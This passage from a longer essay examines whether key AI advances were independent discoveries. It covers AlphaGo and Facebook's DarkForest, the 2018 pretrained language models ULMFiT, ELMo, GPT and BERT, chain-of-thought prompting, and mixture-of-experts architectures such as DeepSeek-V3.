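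| Level | 5 dan amateur | beat a 2 dan professional 5–0 |

Facebook and DeepMind were about equally good at predicting expert moves. AlphaGo's match version even used a smaller, faster network with an accuracy of about 55%. The companies differed in how they used the predictions.

The gap in strength between AlphaGo and DarkForest can be estimated in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo rated 2,890 on a single machine, and Crazy Stone, one of the best commercial programs, rated 1,929. Those tests did not include DarkForest, but Tian and Zhu describe it as about as strong as Crazy Stone. If so, it was nearly 1,000 points behind AlphaGo and would win about one game in 250 against it. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even after giving it a four-stone head start.

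Computing power during play does not explain this, because DarkForest used more GPUs than single-machine AlphaGo. The value network explains about half of the difference. When DeepMind removed it and kept the policy network, tree search and rollouts, AlphaGo's rating fell to 2,416. That version had the same main parts as DarkForest but was almost 500 points above Crazy Stone. The rest presumably came from details of the search and rollouts. For example, AlphaGo used the network's probabilities to guide its whole search, while DarkForest used them only to choose which moves to search. Tian and Zhu tried fast rollouts like AlphaGo's, but these worked less well in their program than Pachi's hand-written rules.

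The value network also had precedents. Researchers had used self-play to train small networks to judge Go positions since 1994. DeepMind made the idea work at full scale, which took far more computing and a solution to the memorization problem. Tian and Zhu's revised paper proposes training one network to choose moves and another to judge positions, but it cites AlphaGo, so it does not show that they thought of this independently.

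Under a looser description, DarkForest and AlphaGo would count as one discovery, combining a move-predicting network with tree search. Both companies were able to make that discovery by 2015, but only DeepMind's program could beat a professional.

### Which program came first

Facebook released its work first. Its first bot began playing on KGS on 31 August 2015, and its paper appeared in November. DeepMind played the Fan Hui match behind closed doors and announced the result on 27 January 2016 (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). Its paper in *Nature* is dated the following day.

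DeepMind's program had beaten Fan Hui, a professional player, about a month before Facebook published even the first draft of its paper, as the Guardian columnist HAL 90210 (2016) pointed out in *No Go*. *Nature* received DeepMind's paper on 11 November 2015. DeepMind's win was not yet public at the end of that year, so Facebook appeared to be leading.

Neither set of dates shows which company started first. AlphaGo's three stages of training took about 29 days in total, so DeepMind must have begun training by early September if it followed that schedule for the October match. Facebook already had a bot online by then. But DeepMind had published its first trial of a deep network with tree search the previous December, before Facebook began.

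A rumor about DeepMind's announcement may have affected when Facebook made its own. On the morning of 27 January, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of the long effort to win at Go, "We're getting close", in a post reproduced in the British Go Association's *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go*. DeepMind's announcement came ten hours later. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* reported that Facebook may have heard that the announcement was coming and rushed out a revision of its own paper. But a leak can hardly explain DarkForest itself, which had been playing in public for five months.

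### Catching up after publication

DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around the start of 2017.

That March, Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo. Little is public about how Tencent trained it. But DeepMind had described AlphaGo's design in *Nature* more than a year earlier, so Fine Art is poor evidence of what a rival could have achieved without that paper.

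Later in 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Its single network gives both move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a predicted result $v$. A tree search guided by the network produces better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program uses them to play a game against itself with the result $z$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

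$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's. The last term discourages large weights, to prevent memorization. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* rates the Fan Hui version at 3,144 Elo points and a fully trained AlphaGo Zero at 5,185.

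Other developers then worked directly from DeepMind's published design. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Facebook's ELF OpenGo as a reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero and reports that Tencent's PhoenixGo uses the AlphaGo Zero architecture. Volunteers donated GPU time for Leela Zero, another replication. It relied on more than published papers, because at various points it also trained on data from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, a form of distillation.

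Catching up took a lot of computation, even with the design available. ELF OpenGo reached superhuman level after two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). That is about 500 times the GPU time that Tian and Zhu needed to train a DarkForest network, though the chips may have differed. The amount of computation needed then fell quickly. KataGo, an open-source program that also builds on AlphaGo Zero, learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, according to an estimate in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

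*MiniZero* (2023) also lists Tian as the first author of the 2019 paper on ELF OpenGo. Facebook originally built the ELF software for real-time strategy games and later used it for Go. With ELF OpenGo, the researcher behind DarkForest produced a superhuman program by using DeepMind's design rather than by developing his own program further. This suggests that DeepMind's lead would have lasted longer if it had published nothing, but how much longer is unclear, because AlphaGo's success had also given Facebook less reason to keep trying.

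## Pretrained language models in 2018

Between January and October 2018, four groups released systems that learned from ordinary text before being trained for a particular task. ULMFiT came from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, and Sebastian Ruder, a doctoral student in Ireland. ELMo came from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, GPT from OpenAI, and BERT from Google. The papers and the researchers' recollections suggest that later groups mostly built on what earlier ones had just published, rather than making the same discovery independently.

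### Plain text first, labeled examples second

Suppose a company wants a program to tell whether a film review is favorable, and it has a few thousand reviews labeled by hand. A network that starts from random weights would have to learn both English and the difference between praise and complaint from those reviews. In the four systems, the network first learns English by pretraining on unlabeled text, and its developers then use the labeled reviews to adapt it to the task.

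Earlier systems usually pretrained only their first layer on unlabeled text. Methods such as word2vec gave each word a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, and words with similar uses got similar vectors. Jacob Devlin's *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models* gives the example of "bank", which has the same vector in "open a bank account" and "on the river bank". The rest of the network had to learn from labeled examples how context changes a word's meaning. Ruder's blog post *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* describes ULMFiT, ELMo and GPT as one shift from pretraining the first layer to pretraining the whole model.

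The four systems built on some of the same earlier work. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google trained an LSTM to predict text and then fine-tuned it to classify documents. An LSTM is a network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. In 2017 two groups produced word vectors that depend on the whole sentence. Salesforce's CoVe took them from a network trained to translate, while Matthew Peters and colleagues took them from a language model, which can be trained without translated text. The same year, Google researchers published the Transformer. Each of its layers updates a token's vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, however far away they are, instead of using a running summary.

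Replacing the LSTM in Dai and Le's procedure with a Transformer gives something close to GPT. OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) calls the approach "a combination of two existing ideas".

### ULMFiT and ELMo

In *Fine-tuned Language Models for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) trained a three-layer LSTM to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles. They then continued the same training on text from the task, such as film reviews. Finally, they added a small classifier on top and trained it and the network together on the task's labels.

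In the last step, the network can lose what it learned from Wikipedia. Howard and Ruder therefore changed the lower layers, which hold more general knowledge, more slowly than the upper ones. Each layer learned at 0.3 times the rate of the layer above. They also trained a second network to predict text backward and averaged the two classifiers' predictions. ULMFiT correctly classified 95.4% of a standard set of film reviews. The previous best was 94.1%, so ULMFiT made 22% fewer errors.

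ELMo followed in February. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained two-layer LSTMs on about 30 million sentences. One direction predicted each word from the words before it, and the other from the words after it. ELMo then froze these networks and supplied their output to a separate model built for each task. For the word at position $k$, that model received

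$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j\, \mathbf{h}_{k,j},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{k,0}$ is the word's vector without context, and $\mathbf{h}_{k,1}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{k,2}$ are the outputs of the two layers with both directions joined. The task model learned the scale $\gamma$ and the weights $s_j$, which add up to 1. It could thus favor the lower layer, which captured more grammar, or the upper one, which captured more of a word's meaning in context. On SQuAD, a test with questions about Wikipedia passages, adding ELMo raised a model's score from 81.1 to 85.8 out of 100.

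### GPT and BERT

OpenAI released GPT on 11 June. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes a 12-layer Transformer trained to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs.

To adapt GPT to a task, OpenAI fine-tuned all its weights and added little more than an output layer. It rewrote each task as a string of text instead of building a new model for each one, as ELMo's users did. One common task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For this, GPT received the two sentences joined by a separator, and the output layer chose among the three answers. OpenAI also kept training GPT on next-token prediction during fine-tuning, at half weight. GPT scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where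 the previous best was 68.9.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) came out in October. It described a Transformer with 24 layers and 340 million weights, trained on books and English Wikipedia and adapted much as OpenAI had adapted GPT. The model scored 80.5 on GLUE. A smaller BERT, the same size as GPT, averaged 79.6 on eight of the GLUE tasks, compared with 75.1 for GPT. Size therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement, although the smaller BERT was also trained on more text than GPT.

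The main difference was what the network had to predict. Take a sentence based on one of Devlin's examples, "the man went to the store to buy a gallon of milk". GPT practices on every word in turn. To predict "store" it has only "the man went to the", which would fit "doctor" or "beach" just as well. If $t_k$ is the token at position $k$, training maximizes

$$\sum_{k} \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

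For BERT, the training software hides some of the words, leaving "the man went to the ___ to buy a ___ of milk". The network can now use "buy" and "milk" to work out "store", and "of milk" to work out "gallon". If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $\tilde{t}$ is the altered sentence, training maximizes

$$\sum_{k \in M} \log p(t_k \mid \tilde{t}).$$

ELMo also used the text on both sides of a word, but it processed each side separately. To predict "store" in "the man went to the store to buy a gallon of milk", one direction used "the man went to the", the other used "to buy a gallon of milk", and no layer combined them. If a deep network uses both sides at once, the prediction is trivial unless the word is hidden. Otherwise, after one layer, the vectors for the neighboring words would already contain information about "store", and the next layer could copy the answer from them.

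The drawback is that BERT has fewer predictions to learn from in each sentence. It predicts 15% of the tokens, or about two of the twelve words here, while GPT predicts them all. Devlin reports that BERT therefore takes slightly longer to finish improving, but that its results are better almost from the start.

BERT's blank marker never appears in real tasks, so the training software used it for only 80% of the chosen tokens, replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the rest unchanged. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text, which helped on tasks with pairs of sentences.

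BERT did much better than GPT on these tests, but learning to fill gaps is poor preparation for writing text from beginning to end. OpenAI kept left-to-right prediction for its later models, including GPT-3, which rivals took much longer to match.

### Who had read whom

The papers' discussions of earlier work mostly follow the order of release:

| Paper | Dai and Le | CoVe and Peters (2017) | ELMo | ULMFiT | GPT |
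|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT, first version | no | yes | yes | – | no |
| ELMo | yes | yes | – | no | no |
| GPT | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| BERT | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Howard and Ruder's ULMFiT paper cited ELMo a month before ELMo came out. The citation was to an anonymous copy of the ELMo paper, *Deep contextualized word representations*, which was then under review for a conference. ELMo had already been working for some time, and the paper dates its leading score on SQuAD's public leaderboard to 17 November 2017.

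A citation shows only that the authors knew of a work by the time they finished writing. For example, the DeepMind group that predicted Go moves in 2014 cited the Edinburgh paper but had learned of it after doing its own experiments. Showing that one group built on another's work requires evidence from the designs or from the people involved.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT that the work builds on Dai and Le's approach and extends ULMFiT. In *The End of Finetuning*, an episode of the *Latent Space* podcast, Howard recalled a joint conversation with a *New York Times* reporter and Alec Radford, GPT's lead author. By his account, Radford said he hadn't tried pretraining on general text because he was fairly sure it would fail. Then he read the ULMFiT paper, did the same thing on a larger scale, and found that it worked even better. In a Hacker News thread under a comment by Al-Khwarizmi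 (2025), Howard added that Radford had started work on GPT right away.

Howard has a stake in the story and was recalling these conversations years later, but his account matches what OpenAI wrote at the time. One of the podcast's hosts also read out Radford's 2018 announcement, which named CoVe, ELMo and ULMFiT as inspirations. The timing is also consistent with his account, since nearly five months passed between the two releases and GPT's pretraining took only one month.

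In 2017, OpenAI had trained a language model on product reviews and found that it picked up sentiment without any labels. OpenAI described GPT as a continuation of that project. Howard and Ruder had also cited the project as a reason to think language models learn useful things, so the two groups influenced each other.

BERT's design drew on GPT. Devlin and colleagues chose the size of the smaller BERT to match GPT and used the same collection of books. They also repeated GPT's argument for training on long continuous passages instead of the shuffled sentences used for ELMo. Kenton Lee, one of BERT's developers, had also worked on ELMo. ELMo's paper, code and trained models were already public, so his work on both projects gives little reason to suspect a leak.

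### Pairs that might be independent

Howard seems to have rediscovered part of Dai and Le's work, the idea of fine-tuning a pretrained language model. He told Latent Space that he had not known about their work, which he found "a bit embarrassing". The first version of his paper with Ruder does not cite it, but a later version does. Howard had reached the idea through image recognition, where researchers routinely took a network trained on a large photo collection and fine-tuned it for other tasks. He also noted that Dai and Le had pretrained only on text from the task's own domain, whereas he started from general text.

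The main ideas of ULMFiT and ELMo may also have been developed independently. ELMo continued its own group's 2017 work, and Howard had demonstrated fine-tuning in his course before he and Ruder wrote the ULMFiT paper. He remembers ELMo appearing several months after that demonstration, but the leaderboard date makes this doubtful. He considers the two methods almost opposites, because ELMo froze the pretrained network and ULMFiT retrained it. They look more like independent solutions to the same problem than like the same discovery made twice.

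No similar case exists for GPT or BERT, because each group knew the earlier systems, acknowledged them, and designed its own in response. BERT was the first of the four systems to be trained by predicting hidden words, though psychologists had used fill-in-the-blank tests since 1953 and a 2016 system had predicted words from the text on both sides. This training method was an improvement on GPT, so it does not count as an independent discovery.

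### If nobody had published

If all four groups had kept their work secret from late 2017 on, while older papers stayed public, ELMo and ULMFiT would probably still have existed, because neither depended on the other for its main idea. GPT would probably have come later, perhaps by a year or more, and BERT would not have appeared in October 2018 in anything like the same form.

The main reason is that few people expected the method to work. Howard says his friends in language research told him it definitely would not. Stephen Merity, who had helped to develop the LSTM that ULMFiT used, also doubted it. Cost was not much of an obstacle. Howard says he had a record result on film reviews within hours of his first attempt, and many laboratories could easily afford eight GPUs. As the theory of multiples would predict, few people tried the experiment, even though it was cheap, because its value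 was not obvious beforehand.

Google had Dai and Le's method from 2015 and the Transformer from 2017, but OpenAI was the first to publish a combination of the two.

OpenAI's own work on reviews also suggests that the delay would have been limited. In the Hacker News thread, William Trask recalled that Phil Blunsom, who led language modeling at DeepMind, had long argued that next-word prediction could lead to general intelligence, though almost nobody agreed. Several well-equipped laboratories were close to this approach, so somebody would probably have tried a large Transformer before long.

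OpenAI learned from ULMFiT mostly that general pretraining worked. It did not adopt ULMFiT's more intricate fine-tuning for GPT and listed such techniques as possible future improvements. ULMFiT was an existence signal for a method as well as a capability. If Howard had only sold an unusually accurate review classifier instead of publishing the method, his customers would not have known that he had first trained it on Wikipedia, though a single careless remark could have revealed this.

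Secrecy that began in 2015 would have changed much more. Google would have had both Dai and Le's method and the Transformer to itself. Howard might still have built ULMFiT, since he used an LSTM and did not know of Dai and Le's work, but OpenAI would have had to invent something like the Transformer before it could build GPT. Google would then have had a good chance of leading by several years, if someone there had thought it worth trying the method with the Transformer.

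## Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting, 2020–2022

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a successor to GPT with 175 billion weights. It wrote fluent prose but struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. Over the next two years, several groups found that GPT-3 and similar models did much better on such problems when the models wrote out the steps before the answer. Players of a computer game noticed this within about two months. The versions of the technique that became famous came from Google researchers a year and a half later.

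### Why writing the steps helps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with a word problem. The task is to find how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model first sees a solved problem about tennis balls. If that example gives only the final answer, the model incorrectly answers 27. If the example also works through the arithmetic, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

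Intermediate steps help because a Transformer puts each token through a fixed number of layers before it predicts the next one. A model that answers immediately has to do all the arithmetic in one pass through those layers, however hard the problem is. If a model with 100 layers writes 30 tokens of working first, each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a calculation can run through as many as 3,100 layers before the answer appears. Each written result also stays in the text, where later passes can use it.

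Short steps are also easier to get right. If a problem has $n$ steps and each has a probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of getting them all right is $p^n$. With five steps, raising $p$ from 90% to 99% increases the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%. The writer Gwern Branwen gives this example in *NN Inner Monologue*, a web page about the technique.

Extra tokens alone are not enough to improve accuracy. Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation for the problem, and accuracy was about the same as without the dots. Every dot is identical, so it cannot carry a result from one pass to the next. Having the model write its reasoning after the answer did not improve accuracy either.

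### Game players and GPT-3

Researchers had trained models on written solutions before GPT-3 existed. For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling and colleagues, 2017), a team at Google's DeepMind assembled 100,000 algebra questions with answers and written explanations, then trained a network to produce the explanation on the way to the answer. That network started from scratch, so it needed a large collection of worked solutions. GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people explain things, so users could try to get it to produce steps without further training.

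At first OpenAI gave only selected users direct access to GPT-3, but anyone could use a version of it through the "Dragon" setting of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, as the blog post *GPT-3* (23 July 2020) explained. According to Branwen, users of the game and of OpenAI's own service discovered that month that GPT-3 could often multiply correctly if they set up a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem one step at a time. It failed at most multiplication when they asked for the answer directly.

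Branwen's list of sources, the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, includes two posts dated 17 July 2020 by a Twitter user called kleptid. It places three items from the message board 4chan before them, including a screenshot of a character doing arithmetic. The dates of the 4chan items are less certain because they depend on the items' position in a list compiled afterwards. The Twitter posts are better supported because a paper cited them in February 2021, before there was a famous technique to claim credit for.

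The same paper cites *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (Robertson, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong with long transcripts from AI Dungeon. Zachary Robertson got GPT-3 to add up the list 9, 3, 4, 5 by splitting the job between two sessions. One removed the first number from the list, and the other added it to a running total, giving 9, 12, 16 and 21. Robertson supplied much of the structure, corrected mistakes such as GPT-3 adding 0 and 4 to get 5, and twice had the game generate a new reply. The post shows that the method could work, but not how often. Robertson called the idea "un-original".

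In February 2021, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) proposed removing the human guide by adding a general sentence such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" and letting GPT-3 do the rest. Reynolds and McDonell explained that this should help because a model that must give its answer in the first token has only one pass to reach it and no equivalent of scratch paper.

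They did not measure how well the sentence worked. The only benchmark results in their paper are for translation from French. In their one mathematical example, they asked GPT-3 for $f(f(3))$ when $f(x) = x \times x$. It wrote out some steps but answered 27 instead of the correct 81.

### Scratchpads and chains of thought at Google

In November 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, in which they trained models to write their working in a marked-off area called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, a model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. They fine-tuned models with up to 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits, and also tested them on nine- and ten-digit numbers. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while models that used one did better the larger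 they were.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to calculate the value of a polynomial. Its accuracy was 31.8% when trained to give the answer directly and 50.7% when trained to use a scratchpad. They also tested a 137-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning it, putting four solved problems before each question. Its accuracy was 8.8% when the examples contained only answers and 20.1% when they contained the steps.

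Scratchpads did not always help. When the group trained the large model on only 374 programming tasks, it correctly predicted the output of ordinary Python programs 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without one. With more training data, the model did better with the scratchpad.

Wei and colleagues published their paper in January 2022 and later extended it to PaLM, a new Google model with 540 billion weights. Instead of training the model, they placed eight short examples before each question, with the reasoning written out in ordinary English. They called this reasoning a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that OpenAI had released the previous autumn, PaLM's accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 on thousands of such problems and reached 33%, or 55% with a second model to check the solutions. PaLM was about three times as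 large as GPT-3, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

Wei and colleagues tested models from five families, the smallest with about 350 million weights, and found that chain-of-thought prompting improved results only in those with around 100 billion or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often did worse than when they answered directly. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest models, but accuracy on single-step problems improved very little or fell.

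Wei and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on peculiarities of their examples. Three people independently wrote reasoning for the same questions, and every version worked much better than examples without reasoning. Of 50 correct answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, 48 followed from correct reasoning and two were reached by chance.

### A single sentence

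In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples too in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, then fed the model's reasoning back to it with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. Reynolds and McDonell had suggested a similar way of ending the reasoning.

Their main tests used a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems.

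| What the model received | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Most of the improvement came from getting the model to write steps at all. Examples with reasoning added another 14 percentage points on MultiArith and 8 on GSM8K. Examples with only answers nearly doubled accuracy on MultiArith, but helped far less than the single sentence did. Instruction training was not essential, because the sentence also raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. The sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions, which often involve no calculation.

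### One discovery or several

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats scratchpads and chains of thought as different techniques. It describes a scratchpad as a workspace where the model stores results and reuses them, and a chain of thought as a plain sequence of steps. This difference is smaller than it sounds. A Transformer can look back at any earlier token in either case, and the apple problem reuses the 3 from the line before. What people had to do to get the steps differed more:

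| Work | Date | How the model came to write steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 2017 | training from scratch on written solutions |
| AI Dungeon players | July 2020 | a person guiding it through a dialogue |
| Reynolds and McDonell | February 2021 | a general instruction, not measured |
| Nye and colleagues | November 2021 | fine-tuning, or a few examples |
| Wei and colleagues | January 2022 | a few examples |
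| Kojima and colleagues | May 2022 | a general instruction, measured |

As Kuhn objected about the conservation of energy, the number of discoverers depends on how the discovery is described. Ling's team already knew in 2017 that a model can learn to reach answers through written steps. The players discovered that a large language model can do this with no further training, and both Google papers demonstrated it again with examples instead of a guide. Reynolds and McDonell had the idea of a single all-purpose sentence more than a year before Kojima and colleagues.

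Patinkin's test, which counts a discovery only if it is an author's central message, would exclude Reynolds and McDonell, because their paper is about writing prompts in general and only a small part covers step-by-step prompts. Excluding them seems right for measuring leads, since they could not have known from one wrong answer that the sentence would quadruple a model's score. The players pass the test more easily, because the whole point of their posts was getting GPT-3 to work through problems.

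Branwen writes that academic groups later "rediscovered" the players' method, but it is unclear whether they did so independently. Reynolds and McDonell credit the players, but Wei and colleagues cite that paper only on how much results vary with the choice of examples. Wei and colleagues present their idea as a combination of two published ones, training on written solutions and GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples. These shared sources are enough to explain the paper without the players' influence. Kojima and colleagues, by contrast, say they started from Wei's method.

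### Two teams at one company

The two Google papers came out about two months apart, but they are not a clear case of independent discovery. Maxwell Nye, a doctoral student at MIT, did most of his work while visiting Google, and Maarten Bosma of Google's Brain team is an author of both papers. Kojima's paper also has an author from the Brain team, Shixiang Shane Gu. Colleagues can share drafts, code and models long before they publish. The sequence therefore shows how fast an idea can develop inside one company, but it is almost no evidence of whether a rival would have reached it alone.

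OpenAI and Google offer a better comparison between rivals, since both trained large models on written solutions in the autumn of 2021. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the worked solutions in GSM8K, while Nye's group at Google fine-tuned models on the steps of sums and programs. The papers appeared within weeks of each other, so neither is likely to have prompted the other's experiments. Both companies could build on Ling's work. But the two projects were only loosely similar, because OpenAI's solutions were in everyday English and most of its improvement came from a model that checked solutions.

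Google also depended on OpenAI's openness. Wei and colleagues used OpenAI's word problems as their main test and ran their method on GPT-3, which OpenAI was by then selling access to. Without these, they could probably have found the same effect using LaMDA, PaLM and several older sets of word problems, but they would have had more trouble showing that it was not peculiar to Google's models.

### Waiting for a large enough model

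The 100-billion-parameter threshold explains why nobody found the prompting technique earlier. GPT-3 was roughly 100 times the size of GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor (Marginal Revolution, July 2020). Anyone who had asked GPT-2 to reason in steps would probably have got nonsense and given up. Once a large enough model was available to the public, players found the technique within weeks, although OpenAI had not told them to look for it. The new model gave everyone who could use it a common starting point, as a published paper can.

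The threshold applies to prompting, not to written steps in general. Nye's addition models had at most 1 billion weights, but they learned to use a scratchpad by training on 100,000 examples. A company without a giant model could therefore have discovered the value of intermediate steps through training, as Ling's team had begun to do in 2017.

Model size also cannot explain the 18 months between the players' posts and Wei's paper. GPT-3 was large enough the whole time, and by 2021 Google had its own model with 137 billion parameters. Researchers probably lacked a reason to take the idea seriously. Reynolds and McDonell observed that people mostly shared successful prompts on blogs and social media, where they appeared as striking transcripts without success rates. GSM8K gave researchers a hard, widely accepted test on which the technique made an obvious difference, and Wei's paper followed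 about three months later.

Secrecy inside OpenAI would not have protected this technique, because a customer could discover it by typing prompts into GPT-3. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 to itself, the players would have had nothing to experiment with, and only the few companies that could train a model of that size could have made the discovery. Google was one of them by 2021, and its researchers later ran the decisive experiments largely on their own models.

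## Mixture-of-experts models and the designs of chip-limited Chinese labs

Chain-of-thought prompting worked only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Such models take a lot of computation to train and run because each token normally passes through every weight. A mixture of experts reduces this computation by sending each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Google researchers published the modern form of the technique in 2017, and most leading open models now use it. Their developers mostly learned it from papers, so its spread is weak evidence about independent discovery. DeepSeek and Moonshot later added their own designs while the US government was restricting China's access to advanced chips. People disagree about whether the restrictions caused those designs.

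### Inside the layer

In each Transformer layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single network with many, called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a typical version. A token enters the layer as a vector $\mathbf{u}$, and every expert $i$ has a vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ that the network learns in training. The router scores each expert by how well the two vectors match:

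$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{e}_i}}.$$

It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Dividing each of these scores by their total gives shares $g_i$ that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs $E_i(\mathbf{u})$ of the chosen experts to the token's vector in those proportions:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{u} + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top } k} g_i\, E_i(\mathbf{u}).$$

Suppose $k$ is 2 and four experts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two get shares of 0.57 and 0.43. The model doesn't run the other two for this token, which saves computation.

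Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Those experts then get more training, improve faster and attract still more tokens, as Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) observed in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. The neglected experts take up memory but contribute little. Because developers spread the experts over many chips, the chips with neglected experts also sit idle while the others are overloaded.

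Shazeer's group added a penalty to the training objective. They summed each expert's shares over a batch of text, divided the standard deviation of these sums by their mean, squared the result and multiplied it by a constant that the developers choose. If one of two experts has a sum of 90 and the other 10, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 40 and the penalty is 0.64 times the constant. If both have 50, the penalty is zero.

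### 671 billion weights, 37 billion in use

DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the weights layer by layer. Each of the 58 mixture-of-experts layers has 257 experts, and each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million weights. One expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 for each token. Each layer therefore stores 11.3 billion expert weights but uses only 0.4 billion per token.

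| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 58 layers | 656.5 | 23.0 |
| Attention in all 61 layers | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward networks in the first three layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Token vectors, output layer and routers | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 671 | 37 |

The arithmetic per token depends on how many weights are in use, so V3 needs about one-eighteenth as much as an ordinary model with 671 billion weights. An ordinary model of that size would probably perform better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller. The technique does not save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and all 671 billion weights therefore have to be ready on the chips.

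### One ancestor, many adopters

Mixture-of-experts models go back to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton also co-wrote the 2017 Google paper, which cites seven papers from 2013 to 2015 that proposed networks in which only some parts run for each input. None of the seven had shown a large gain.

Shazeer and colleagues blamed practical obstacles. GPUs are much better at arithmetic than at switching between paths, and the links between them are slow. Each expert also gets only a small part of each batch. If a router picks 4 of 256 experts for each of 1,024 words, an expert gets 16 words on average, too few to use a GPU efficiently. The Google group pooled batches from many GPUs to give each expert more words. On a standard test of next-word prediction, one of their models beat the best published result with 6% of the computation per word,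 after the same number of passes through the training text. Their largest model had 137 billion weights.

Those models used LSTMs. Google moved the technique to Transformers in 2020 with GShard, a translation model with 600 billion weights. In 2021 it published the Switch Transformer, which sent each token to a single expert and had up to 1.6 trillion weights, and GLaM, a language model with 1.2 trillion. Other developers built models of similar size that year. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion weights, and Alibaba trained trillion-weight versions of its M6 model. Meta published a model with 1.1 trillion weights and new ways of assigning tokens to experts.

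OpenAI did not describe the design of GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023. That summer, people outside the company reported that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, which OpenAI has not confirmed. In December the French company Mistral released Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer. In February 2024 Google said that Gemini 1.5 used the technique. Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI released open mixture-of-experts models in 2025.

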